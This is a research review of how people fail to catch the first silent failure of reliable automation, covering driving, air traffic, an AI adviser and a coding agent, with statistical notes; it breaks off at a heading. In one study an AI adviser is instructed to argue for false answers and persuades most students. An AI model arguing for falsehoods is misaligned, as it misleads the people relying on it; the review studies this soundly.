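In the 1990s, engineers were planning highways on which cars would drive themselves in tightly spaced columns, or platoons. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues put 20 people in a simulator of such a highway for *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System* (1999). Participants rode either at the head of a platoon or inside it, one second or a quarter of a second behind the car in front. In a special run at the head of the platoon, another car merged in front and the automation did not slow down for it. Unless the driver took over, the gap would shrink to 0.1 metres.

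Half of the 20 drivers never responded. According to slides from a later talk by De Waard, 5% (one driver) responded early, 30% (six) took longer and 15% (three) responded last, apparently too late to help much.

The experiment included only one failure, which happened only with the automation on, so there is no manual baseline. The drivers also had some reason not to react. They had just spent time following another car at a gap of a quarter of a second, about 7 metres at 100 km/h, so they knew that automated cars drove much closer together than people do. A driver who assumed that the car would stop before a collision would have been right, because it would have stopped ten centimetres short.

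### Thirty minutes on a test track

Nearly twenty years later, researchers at Volvo ran a similar test with a real car, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). They tested 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, in three experiments on a rural test track in Sweden. For 30 minutes, each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another XC90 at up to 70 km/h. It did both almost perfectly. There was no other traffic, and the participants thought the study was about what it was like to ride in a self-driving car.

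Then the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a balloon replica of a car or a full garbage bag. The participant had about three seconds to avoid it. The object had also been visible for a few seconds on a curve shortly before, until the lead car hid it again.

In one experiment, experimenters gave 30 people only brief instructions to supervise the car and asked them to keep their hands off the wheel. The car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit an object. Six people steered, only one of them before the car braked. Eleven had earlier looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, the longest for 39.6 seconds. One participant was asleep when the object appeared. The car stopped in time, so the 24 people who did nothing were not wrong to rely on it, and the experiment cannot show how many of them would have crashed if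 it had not braked.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and the researchers did much more to prepare the drivers. Sixteen people read a two-page manual explaining their responsibilities and the car's limitations, and the dashboard displayed a warning when they looked away for too long. Another 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom between a day and two weeks before the drive. The training included a video about obstacles the car would not detect. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

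| Preparation | Reminders | Object | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, a striking share given that they had been trained. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but with groups of 15, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

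As intended, the reminders eliminated long glances away from the road, and Victor and colleagues report that the drivers who crashed were looking at the object. When asked why they had not acted, most of these drivers said they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to do something. One said they had trusted it because "the car had acted error-free during the drive thus far".

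The claim that the drivers crashed with their eyes on the object is truer of the last two seconds than of the whole approach. Among the 60 trained drivers, about half of those who crashed had glanced away between 10 and 15 seconds before the conflict, compared with a quarter of those who did not crash. In the last five seconds, 38% of those who crashed glanced away, compared with 7% of those who did not. Looking at the object was clearly not enough to prevent a crash, but the drivers who crashed also watched the road less steadily.

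Whether this was an automation failure depends on the definition. The researchers had told the drivers that the car could not detect objects in the road, so it worked as described. But in practice the 60 trained drivers faced a silent first failure, because the car had coped with everything they had encountered until then and gave no warning.

### Did an earlier failure help?

The 16 drivers who read the manual had already experienced a different failure about 15 minutes into the drive, when the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Victor and colleagues included this event to find out whether people do badly only at the first failure. Six of the 16 (38%) did not steer back, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 (31%) hit the garbage bag. The results differ by only one person, and the two events may not have been equally hard to handle.

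The table allows a better comparison, with 15 trained drivers who had the same kind of reminder and met the same bag after the same 30 minutes, but as their first failure. Four of them crashed, compared with five of the 16 who had already experienced the drift, so the earlier failure brought no visible benefit. This evidence is weak. The trained drivers knew more about the car's limitations, which could have hidden a benefit from the drift. The groups were also so small that the data are compatible with the drift having lowered the crash rate by about 25 percentage points or raised it by about 35.

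If the driver did nothing about the drift, the car steered itself back into its lane after 8 to 18 seconds. A driver who waited saw the car correct its own mistake, which is a reason to leave the next problem to the car as well.

Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of conflict may not carry over to another, or that the drivers' trust had recovered within 15 minutes. The first suggestion is consistent with the Berlin experiments, in which people who had practised with silent failures still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Testing the second would require a group that encountered the bag a minute or two after the drift.

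### From surprise to steering

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and noted when drivers first looked surprised, touched the wheel, began to steer and pressed the brake.

The drivers who crashed responded later than those who didn't at every stage except braking, which hardly anyone did. A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel before the impact, and about half never steered. All 55 drivers who avoided a crash had begun to steer at least a second before they reached the object.

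The researchers then compared drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the conflict. On a seven-point scale, 46 drivers gave high ratings, 26 gave low ones and four gave ratings in the middle. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and they made up 46% of it.

| Median time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
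| Hands on wheel, if not there already | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

The low-trust and high-trust drivers noticed something odd at almost the same time, but the high-trust drivers waited longer before they acted. The object came fully into view about 2.5 seconds before the car reached it. The typical low-trust driver steered about 0.6 seconds after the object was fully visible, and the typical high-trust driver about 1.4 seconds after. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the extra 0.8 seconds.

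Noticing the object late may still have mattered among the high-trust drivers. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The drivers who crashed had also looked at the road less in the moments before the object came into view, about 70% of the time compared with 86% for those who did not crash. An earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the half-hour drive.

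The trust ratings warrant some caution because the drivers gave them after the event. Drivers who hit the garbage bag might cite trust in the car to explain the collision, while those who swerved in time might remember having had doubts. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the link only as an association.

Their result on hands is stronger, because the researchers assigned which drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. US investigators had found long periods of hands-off driving before several real crashes, and European rules required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel. But on the test track, holding the wheel did not make people steer sooner. With the requirement, the median driver began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds without it. Nine of the 30 drivers with the requirement crashed, compared with seven of the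 30 trained drivers without it.

Drivers showed surprise roughly two seconds earlier for the balloon car than for the smaller bag, but they did not steer significantly earlier.

### When the car asks for help

*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) analysed the drives of 48 people who met the balloon car on the same track after 30 minutes. Of these, 33 rode in a car that they did not have to supervise, so they could read or use their phones. A driver hidden in the back seat was really steering with a second set of controls, a method called Wizard of Oz. The car asked these 33 people to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before it would reach the balloon car, and they took over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. The other 15 steered themselves and used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

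The first row of the table comes from Victor and colleagues' experiment, and the others come from this one.

| Condition | Hit the balloon car |
|---|---|
| Supervised assistance, no warning | 8 of 30 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0 of 15 |
| Take-over request at 9 seconds | 0 of 17 |
| Take-over request at 18 seconds | 0 of 16 |

None of the 33 people who had been free to read a magazine crashed, compared with 8 of the 30 trained people who had been watching the road. This difference is very unlikely to be chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002), although the true crash rate for the magazine group could still be up to about 9%. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, concludes that a clear and early request to take over leaves drivers in no doubt that they have to deal with whatever comes next.

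The drivers with adaptive cruise control steered for themselves, so they are close to a manual baseline. None of them crashed, so the scenario was probably not too hard. The comparison with the 8 of 30 who crashed is between two experiments with different instructions, and with only 15 drivers using adaptive cruise control, the p-value is about 0.04. Still, it suggests that supervised steering assistance did harm in this situation, as in the imaginary study B.

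Adding take-over requests would not fix silent failures like those in the earlier experiments, where the car could not detect the object and so could not warn anyone about it. In the later experiment, the researchers knew where the balloon car was and timed the request to come at least six seconds before the object was in plain view. A real car could give such an early warning for a motorway exit or for roadworks on its map, but probably not for a garbage bag that fell off a truck a minute ago.

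The timing also helps explain why these drivers did so well compared with people in simulators. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, most simulator studies issue the request when the obstacle appears, typically seven seconds before a collision. Drivers then have to look up, find the wheel and switch off the automation while the obstacle gets closer. A driver who swerves late and hard may therefore have had too little time, rather than having lost skill. On the test track, people had six seconds to do this because some drivers in an earlier study had needed that long. Those with the 18-second request often began to brake before the lead car had moved aside, while those with the 9-second request responded slightly later than the drivers with adaptive cruise control.

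Pipkorn adds that people may take more risks in a simulator because they know they cannot get hurt, and that simulators often lack the motion that helps drivers control a real car. But the test-track drivers worked for the carmaker and had a safety driver or researcher in the car, so they may have felt fairly safe too.

### Longer runs and repeated requests

If people become less ready as a reliable run goes on, they should take over more slowly after a long period of automation than after a short one. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested this with 17 drivers, who each played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, once for 4.5 minutes and once for 14. Each time, the car then signalled the driver to take over, and a few seconds later the car ahead moved aside to reveal traffic cones that the driver had to steer between.

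Nobody crashed, but drivers took an average of 2.9 seconds to take over after the short period and 3.5 seconds after the long one. Most of the difference came from four people whose first attempt after the long period failed because they clicked the two buttons instead of holding them down. Without those four, the average after the long period was 3.1 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore blame the design of the buttons more than fatigue. This is plausible, but forgetting how to take over is also an effect of going a while without doing it.

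The drivers began to steer between the cones slightly earlier after automation than when driving by hand. But they always did the manual run first, so they knew the cones well by the time the car signalled them to take over. The experiment also provides little evidence about very long runs. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that two simulator studies found worse driving after the longer period, one comparing 10 minutes with an hour and the other 25 minutes with 50.

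Take-over requests are easy to repeat, unlike surprises, so researchers can readily use them to compare first and later encounters. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a review of 129 studies in which average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Prior practice was one of the factors that affected these times. This is a kind of first-exposure effect, but a take-over request is not a failure of the automation. A person who presses the right buttons sooner the second time has learned a procedure and may be no better at noticing a silent failure.

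Where drivers look seems to change less with practice. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022), 30 people drove a Wizard of Oz car on public roads in Gothenburg. During four periods of automated driving, each lasting four to six minutes and ending with a take-over request, they could do as they liked. They looked at the road about 41% of the time with the automation on, compared with 75% when driving by hand. One person looked away for about five minutes, nearly a whole period.

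The request at first drew drivers' eyes away from the road. One second after it, only 8% were looking ahead, because most were looking at the display behind the steering wheel. They took about 15 seconds to look at the road as much as they did in manual driving. This pattern hardly changed over the four requests. In the first six seconds after each request, the typical driver looked at the road 35% to 37% of the time. Drivers watched the road somewhat more before the first request than before the later ones, as expected if they were relaxing, but the difference was not significant.

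*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, a later paper by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues from the same group, reports consistent results. Every driver switched off the automation within 10 seconds, and where drivers were looking when the request came mattered more than how many requests they had already received. However, the drivers on the Gothenburg road had practised taking over several times before the test, so even the first of the four measured requests was not their first, and finding a large effect of novelty would have required measuring the practice.

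### Cars that have failed before

Experiments on silent failures can separate first failures from later ones by varying the errors the car makes beforehand. Fu and colleagues did this in *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), with 48 drivers who had to monitor their cars' automatic emergency braking in a simulated suburb. The system missed hazards for some drivers, braked when there was nothing there for others, and worked perfectly for the rest. All the drivers then faced a potentially fatal failure.

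Drivers with less sensitive systems, which tend to miss hazards, were more vigilant and handled the dangerous failure better. This is the best evidence for a first-failure effect among the driving studies here, because the failure was the first for drivers with the perfect system but not for those with the less sensitive one. It also suggests that the kind of earlier failure matters, since unnecessary braking, though very noticeable, did not prepare drivers for a missed hazard as well as earlier misses did. Drivers whose car brakes too readily may even come to believe that it will never fail to brake.

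The experiment varied the failure rate, though, so it did not isolate the difference between a first failure and a second. Drivers whose cars had missed several hazards might have become vigilant because misses were common, and a single miss might not have had the same effect. Fu and colleagues also found that drivers did worse with more automation, whichever way the system erred, so earlier misses did not cancel out the general disadvantage of automation.

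Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, made silent failures familiar to drivers by including one in every 15-second trial. People in a simulator watched the car steer itself around a bend until it began to drift off course. The faults ranged from negligible to severe enough that the driver had to act quickly. In 24 trials the fault was one of four that were repeated, and in another 24 the faults varied, so the drivers knew that something would go wrong but not exactly when or how badly. Sometimes they also had to count letters played through a speaker.

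Drivers took longer to respond when the fault was mild, and the listening task also affected how they responded. Mole and colleagues used the results to build a statistical model of how individual drivers would respond to faults they had not yet met. The model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The drivers had their eyes on the road and expected a fault within seconds, so the prediction is closer to a best case than to what would happen after months of trouble-free driving. The prediction also means that removing the first-failure effect altogether would not make silent steering failures safe.

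In an experiment described in the same paper, adaptive cruise control silently stopped working. Drivers were slower to brake than people driving manually, and slower still when the situation was less urgent. Pipkorn and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, but say the comparison group used ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic. If so, both groups had their feet off the pedals, and the difference probably came from what they expected the car to do.

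### Hands-off assistance

By 2026 the question had become more practical, because some carmakers were offering or developing systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still required them to supervise. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 48 people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision. Each person drove twice manually and twice with hands-off automation, in daylight and after dark. Every drive contained six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, and three of them became hazards.

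Most people driving by hand reacted before the pedestrian or car had become an actual danger, but with the automation on, they more often waited until it had. They noticed hazards later at night than during the day, but their response times did not differ significantly.

This resembles the delay on the Volvo test track, but here the experimenters had told the drivers that the car could not detect or respond to any hazard, so they had no reason to expect it to act. The experimenters had also told them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may explain some of the waiting. Braking early for a pedestrian who then stopped at the kerb would have switched the system off unnecessarily. A driver with the same instructions in a real car might reasonably wait as well, though waiting would be somewhat less safe.

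Lee and colleagues mention a recent experiment by Hussain and others in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off. This seems to contradict the Volvo result, perhaps because the kinds of failure differed. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which drivers who ignored warnings to watch the road had to put their hands back on the wheel, and more of them then corrected a silent drift out of the lane. Drivers holding the wheel can feel the car steer the wrong way, just as the pilots at Delft could feel the control column move, but they can't feel an obstacle such as a garbage bag through the wheel.

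The length of the drive may matter too. In another simulator study that Lee and colleagues describe, people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, they did about as well with Level 2 automation as when driving by hand, but with the automation on, their performance declined more over the drive.

None of this tests a first failure after long experience with a hands-off car. Lee and colleagues put the six events in random order and varied the order of the drives to reduce the effects of learning. That is sensible for a study of lighting, but it averages out any difference between the first hazard and the rest. Their drivers met 12 events with the automation on, six of them real hazards, whereas the owner of a hands-off car may drive for months before meeting a hazard that the car does not handle.

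## One failure in near-perfect automation, 2019 to 2026

Researchers usually study first failures with a computer task in which the automation makes only one or two errors, because they cannot lend people a hands-off car for months and wait for it to miss a hazard. Molloy and Parasuraman used such a task in a 1996 experiment with 36 students. Since 2019, researchers have run larger versions of this design, recorded where people looked, and varied what they told people about the automation beforehand. The newest experiments replace the gauges and radar screens of earlier tasks with AI advisers and coding agents.

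### Two errors in forty minutes

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation erred only twice, once by silently failing to report something it should have and once by raising a false alarm. About 25 people (34%) identified the miss, and about 49 (67%) the false alarm. Everyone worked with the automation, so the study had no manual baseline.

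Foroughi and colleagues do not state in their abstract whether they varied the order of the two errors. If the miss always came first, people who caught it would have been on their guard by the time of the false alarm, so the false alarm's higher detection rate could partly be a first-failure effect. But this cannot explain the whole difference. At most 25 of the 49 people who caught the false alarm had also caught the miss, so at least 24 of the 48 who overlooked the miss caught the false alarm. For those 48, the false alarm was in effect the first failure.

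If the false alarm came first, at least 24 of the 49 people who had just caught one automation error then missed the next.

An earlier experiment from the same group also suggests that the kind of error matters a great deal. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Errors were common, so nearly all of them came after the first. People still failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, compared with about twice as often in the near-perfect experiment.

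In the 2019 experiment, people also caught about the same share of errors on every display, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention almost equally. Someone trying to catch as many errors as possible would have watched the 70% display most, since it erred six times as often as the 95% one. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people by default trust or distrust a group of displays as a whole. This complicates counting first failures, because the first error on the most reliable display hardly surprises someone who has already watched the display beside it go wrong several times.

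In the 2023 experiment, people who caught the false alarm had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes around it. Half of that window came after the error, so noticing it may have caused some of the added complexity. People who caught the failures also looked at the centre feed for longer and returned to it more often.

Trust ratings rose among people who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. Bailey and Scerbo's results had left open this reverse causation, in which people trust the system because they missed its failure. Trust may still have contributed to the misses, but ratings collected after a silent failure are poor evidence of why people missed it.

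### A simulated sector and the degree of automation

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run experiments with a simulated air traffic control sector, several of them with only one automation failure. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes the task. A map shows about eight aircraft at a time, moving along fixed paths. The participant accepts aircraft as they enter the sector, hands them off as they leave, and looks for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come within 5 nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet between their altitudes.

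To find a conflict, the participant projects both aircraft forward to see how close they will get. To resolve it, the participant clicks on the two aircraft, and one of them climbs 1,000 feet. If nobody acts in time, an alarm sounds and the aircraft turn yellow.

The degree of automation describes how much responsibility a system has across four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out an action. The degree is higher when the system does more at a given stage or takes on later stages. Among the Western Australian aids, a low-degree one highlights pairs of aircraft that might conflict, while a higher-degree one changes an aircraft's altitude by itself.

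A meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, summarised by Griffiths and colleagues, found that a higher degree of automation reduces workload and improves routine performance, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) explains the name by comparing working automation to a standing tree. The effect concerns the consequences of any failure, not only the first.

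### Telling people when to expect a failure

In most experiments, participants learn how reliable the automation is by using it. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, separated what participants were told about reliability from what they experienced. Some participants worked without automation, while the others had automation that found and resolved conflicts but missed one. The experimenters told some participants that its reliability would stay constant and others that it would vary. They also timed the failure to occur when participants expected reliability to be either high or low.

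People detected the failure better if they expected low reliability when it happened. None of them had yet seen the automation fail, so the difference came from the instructions rather than from a shorter or less perfect run of successes. Experience still affected trust, which rose during the session before the failure. Trust was also higher when people expected high reliability, so it is unclear whether the instructions affected detection through trust or through expectancy.

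General warnings have worked less well. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, most people given only a general warning overlooked the aid's first silent failure. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but people would plausibly find it easier to watch closely for a few risky minutes than to stay suspicious for a whole session. The advice would help a real controller only if somebody knew in advance when the automation was likely to fail. Frequent warnings that never came true would probably also lose their effect.

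Automation lowered workload in this experiment, but participants did no better at the tasks they still did by hand, and they reported feeling more disengaged. Bowden and colleagues took this to mean that participants had not used their spare capacity well. But these tasks may have left little room for improvement, as they did in Griffiths and colleagues' later experiment, where nearly everyone accepted and handed off every aircraft correctly.

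Another approach is to give operators tools to check the automation when they choose. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on such tools by Bowden, Long and Loft. The Berlin experiments suggest that these tools have limits, since a voluntary check helps only if the operator thinks to make it and takes in the result.

### When there are two aids

The Western Australian researchers also tested whether a simple aid can protect people against the failure of a more powerful one. The simple aid highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while the powerful aid resolved conflicts itself. The researchers divided 192 participants among four arrangements. There was only one failure, whichever aids a participant had.

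| Aids provided | What failed | Miss rate compared with the resolving aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving aid | Resolving aid | – |
| Both | Resolving aid only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting aid | Highlighting aid | 42 points higher |

People whose highlighting aid kept working detected the resolving aid's failure 23.6 seconds faster than people who had only the resolving aid. They also missed it less often, by 8 percentage points, though that is only about four people if the groups were equal in size. The screen still highlighted the pair that the resolving aid had failed to separate.

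The last row is more surprising, because the lumberjack effect implies that people should cope better when a simple aid fails than when a powerful one does, and here they did much worse. The table does not give the miss rates, but a miss rate cannot be negative, so the rate for the resolving aid alone must have been at least 8%. That means at least 50% of the people who had only the simpler highlighting aid missed its single failure.

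The researchers attribute the result to people relying on the highlighting to tell them where to look. Cues that point at targets cause a similar problem. If an aid marks every pair worth examining, its user has no reason to examine the others. An aid that silently resolves conflicts gives no such guidance, so its user may go on scanning the whole map. On this account, whether an aid directs people's attention, as highlighting constantly does, matters more than how much of the task it performs.

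### The same aids with six failures

Griffiths and colleagues used much the same pair of aids but made them fail far more often. They gave 102 students a highlighting aid and another 102 a resolving aid. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios, in which the aid handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six. The students had to resolve the missed conflicts themselves, which the researchers call returning to manual.

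This time the result fitted the lumberjack effect. Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts 12.1 seconds faster than those with the resolving aid, and the two groups resolved about the same share of them.

So people coped somewhat better with the highlighting aid than with the resolving aid when each failed six times, but much worse when each failed once. A first-failure effect could explain the reversal. Until the highlighting aid first misses a pair, people can ignore unmarked aircraft without consequence. When they overlook a missed conflict, the alarm alerts them, which gives them a reason to check unmarked aircraft from then on. This feedback is as clear as in the Berlin simulator.

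This is a guess based on two experiments that also differed in other ways. Griffiths and colleagues' students had spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft by eye and another half-hour controlling the sector by hand, so they were well practised at finding conflicts without help. The researchers analysed all six failures together. Because 102 people experienced a first failure of each aid, analysing the first failure separately from the other five could test the idea quite well.

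The experiment mainly tested whether people's state of mind predicts how they will handle the next failure. The simulation paused every three minutes, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. A student who would normally resolve 70% of missed conflicts would then resolve about 57%. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.4.

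However, a one-point rise in trust multiplied the odds by 1.36. A simple account of complacency would predict the opposite. In an earlier experiment with the resolving aid, the same group had found that people responded more slowly after their trust rose, but the 2025 experiment did not reproduce this. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better sense of when the aid would fail. People could learn this from an aid that fails every 15 minutes, but not from one they have never seen fail.

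About 85% of the variation in the students' response times was within individuals, from one failure to the next, rather than between students. A slow response to a single failure is therefore weak evidence that someone is poor at monitoring.

An older thesis, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, examined more directly what happens after one failure. It used an air traffic simulation to compare an aid that only gathered information with aids that did more. When the automation was unreliable, people with the more powerful aids took longer to detect upcoming collisions. They had also kept track of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations less well, which statistically accounted for the delay.

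General Aviation News (2009) reported on what seems to be the same research. The experimenter expected one failure to make people more cautious, and so ran another scenario with a second failure. The groups with more automation were still slower to detect it, as in the imaginary study B, where the disadvantage of automation outlasts the first failure. This result does not rule out a first-failure effect, because it only compares the groups at the second failure. All of them could have become faster after the first failure while the differences between them stayed the same.

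### An AI adviser's first false answer

People now take advice from AI systems that argue for their answers in ordinary language, but very few experiments on these systems separately report how people respond to a first error. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI language model. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. After each conversation, the students answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

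In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time for some students, half the time for others, and never for the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. When that meant arguing for a false answer, 23 of the 24 students whose adviser had been right all four times accepted it (96%), compared with 15 of the 21 whose adviser had been wrong twice (71%).

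This experiment is close to the strict test for a first-failure effect. Both groups received the false advice in the fifth conversation, after the same amount of practice, but it was the adviser's first error for one group and its third for the other. An exact test on these two rates gives a p-value of about 0.04. Jones and colleagues' comparison, which also includes students whom the adviser steered towards the right answer, gives p-values of 0.09 for the answers and 0.03 for the change in confidence. Because the adviser had already made two errors with the second group, the experiment does not show the effect of a single earlier error.

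The rates themselves are so high partly because the fifth question was one on which the student felt very unsure. Average confidence was 21%, compared with 91% on the earlier questions. Following the adviser was also often sensible. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a success rate from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After four correct answers out of four it gives

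$$\frac{4+1}{4+2} \approx 83\%$$

as the chance that the next answer is right. After two out of four it gives 50%. A student who was close to guessing therefore had good reason to defer to the first adviser, and nothing in the second adviser's record justified deferring to it. By that standard the 71% is a worse performance than the 96%.

Students believed false answers even without a prior run of good advice. In the first conversation, when the adviser had no record, it persuaded 61% of the students with whom it argued for a false answer, even though they had felt confident about those questions. Reliance on the AI started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Four correct answers, in conversations lasting little more than a minute each, are also a very short run.

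In later experiments, Jones and colleagues varied whether people saw the correct answers. With this feedback, people followed consistently helpful advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without it, they followed the helpful ones 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%. The cueing experiments had left open whether people would stop following bad advice if they learned it was bad. Here, with the task unchanged, they did so only when they had feedback. These experiments compared whole track records rather than first and second errors, but a first-failure effect that depends on feedback should work the same way.

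### A coding agent's hidden mistakes

An AI adviser leaves the final answer to its user, whereas a coding agent writes and edits the program itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an obvious fault that failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. In a billing task, for example, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had actually performed.

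Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The improvement remained after adjusting for task difficulty. This looks like a first-failure effect for silent defects, but it did not follow a long reliable run. Many participants had seen the agent fail visibly before they met the first silent defect, and some met that defect on their first task. Practice with the tasks may also have helped. Participants also learned something about the experiment from the feedback, and one said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

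Participants recognised the defect more often in the second round, in 54% of cases instead of 31%, although in both rounds they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests on about 92% of the silent-defect tasks. As in the Berlin simulator, they did not always understand the evidence they looked at, and in five cases they did not realise that a result they had produced exposed the defect. Their confidence barely changed between the rounds, and they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they had left a defect in place.

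The visible failures seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues say a single success may be enough to restore people's trust, but they call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people.

Another reason for doubt is that the six people fell to 9%, while participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it 39% of the time. If the warning had simply worn off, the six should have returned to about 39%. Chance and task difficulty probably account for some of the drop, since the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

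## Measuring an event that each participant can meet for the first time only once

Each person can experience the first failure of a system only once, so an experimenter can't repeat the measurement on the same person, as they could when measuring reaction time. If the failure is silent, the main result from each person is a single yes or no for whether they noticed it. Getting more data requires recruiting more people, and most of the experiments recruited few.

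### How uncertain the miss rates are

In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, people doing three flight tasks detected 14 of 24 single failures, or 58%. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result like this. For $n$ independent observations with an observed rate $\hat p$, Wilson's method gives the interval

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

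For 14 out of 24, it runs from about 39% to 76%. The true detection rate could be well below half or about three-quarters.

Even that interval is a little too narrow, because the 24 failures came from 12 people who met two each, and someone who misses one failure is probably more likely to miss another. In the extreme case where each person's two results always agreed, there would effectively be only 12 observations, and the interval would widen to 32–81%.

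Larger experiments estimate the crash rate more precisely. On the Volvo test track, 21 of the 76 drivers whose cars did not brake hit the object, which gives an interval of about 19% to 39%. But Victor and colleagues divided these drivers into groups of 15 or 16 to compare kinds of preparation. In a group where 4 of 15 crashed, the interval is 11% to 52%.

A perfect score in a small study also doesn't rule out a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance that none of 12 participants misses the failure is $(1-p)^{12}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 22%. So about one operator in five could still miss the failure.

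Comparing two groups takes many more people than estimating one rate. In the pooled flight-simulator studies, Wickens and colleagues found miss rates of 0.48 for first events and 0.29 for later ones. Suppose these are the true rates, and that an experimenter wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. With $p_1=0.48$, $p_2=0.29$ and $\bar p$ as their average, the number of people needed in each group is

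$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 102.$$

A more conservative version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives about 112. With 20 people per group, the experiment would detect this quite large difference less than a quarter of the time.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. If 10 of 20 people in one group miss their first failure, the difference is significant on an exact test only if at most three of the 20 in the other group miss theirs. The gap must therefore be at least 35 percentage points, nearly twice the true difference of 19 in this example. A reader who sees only significant results would think the effect is much larger than it is.

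### Choosing a test

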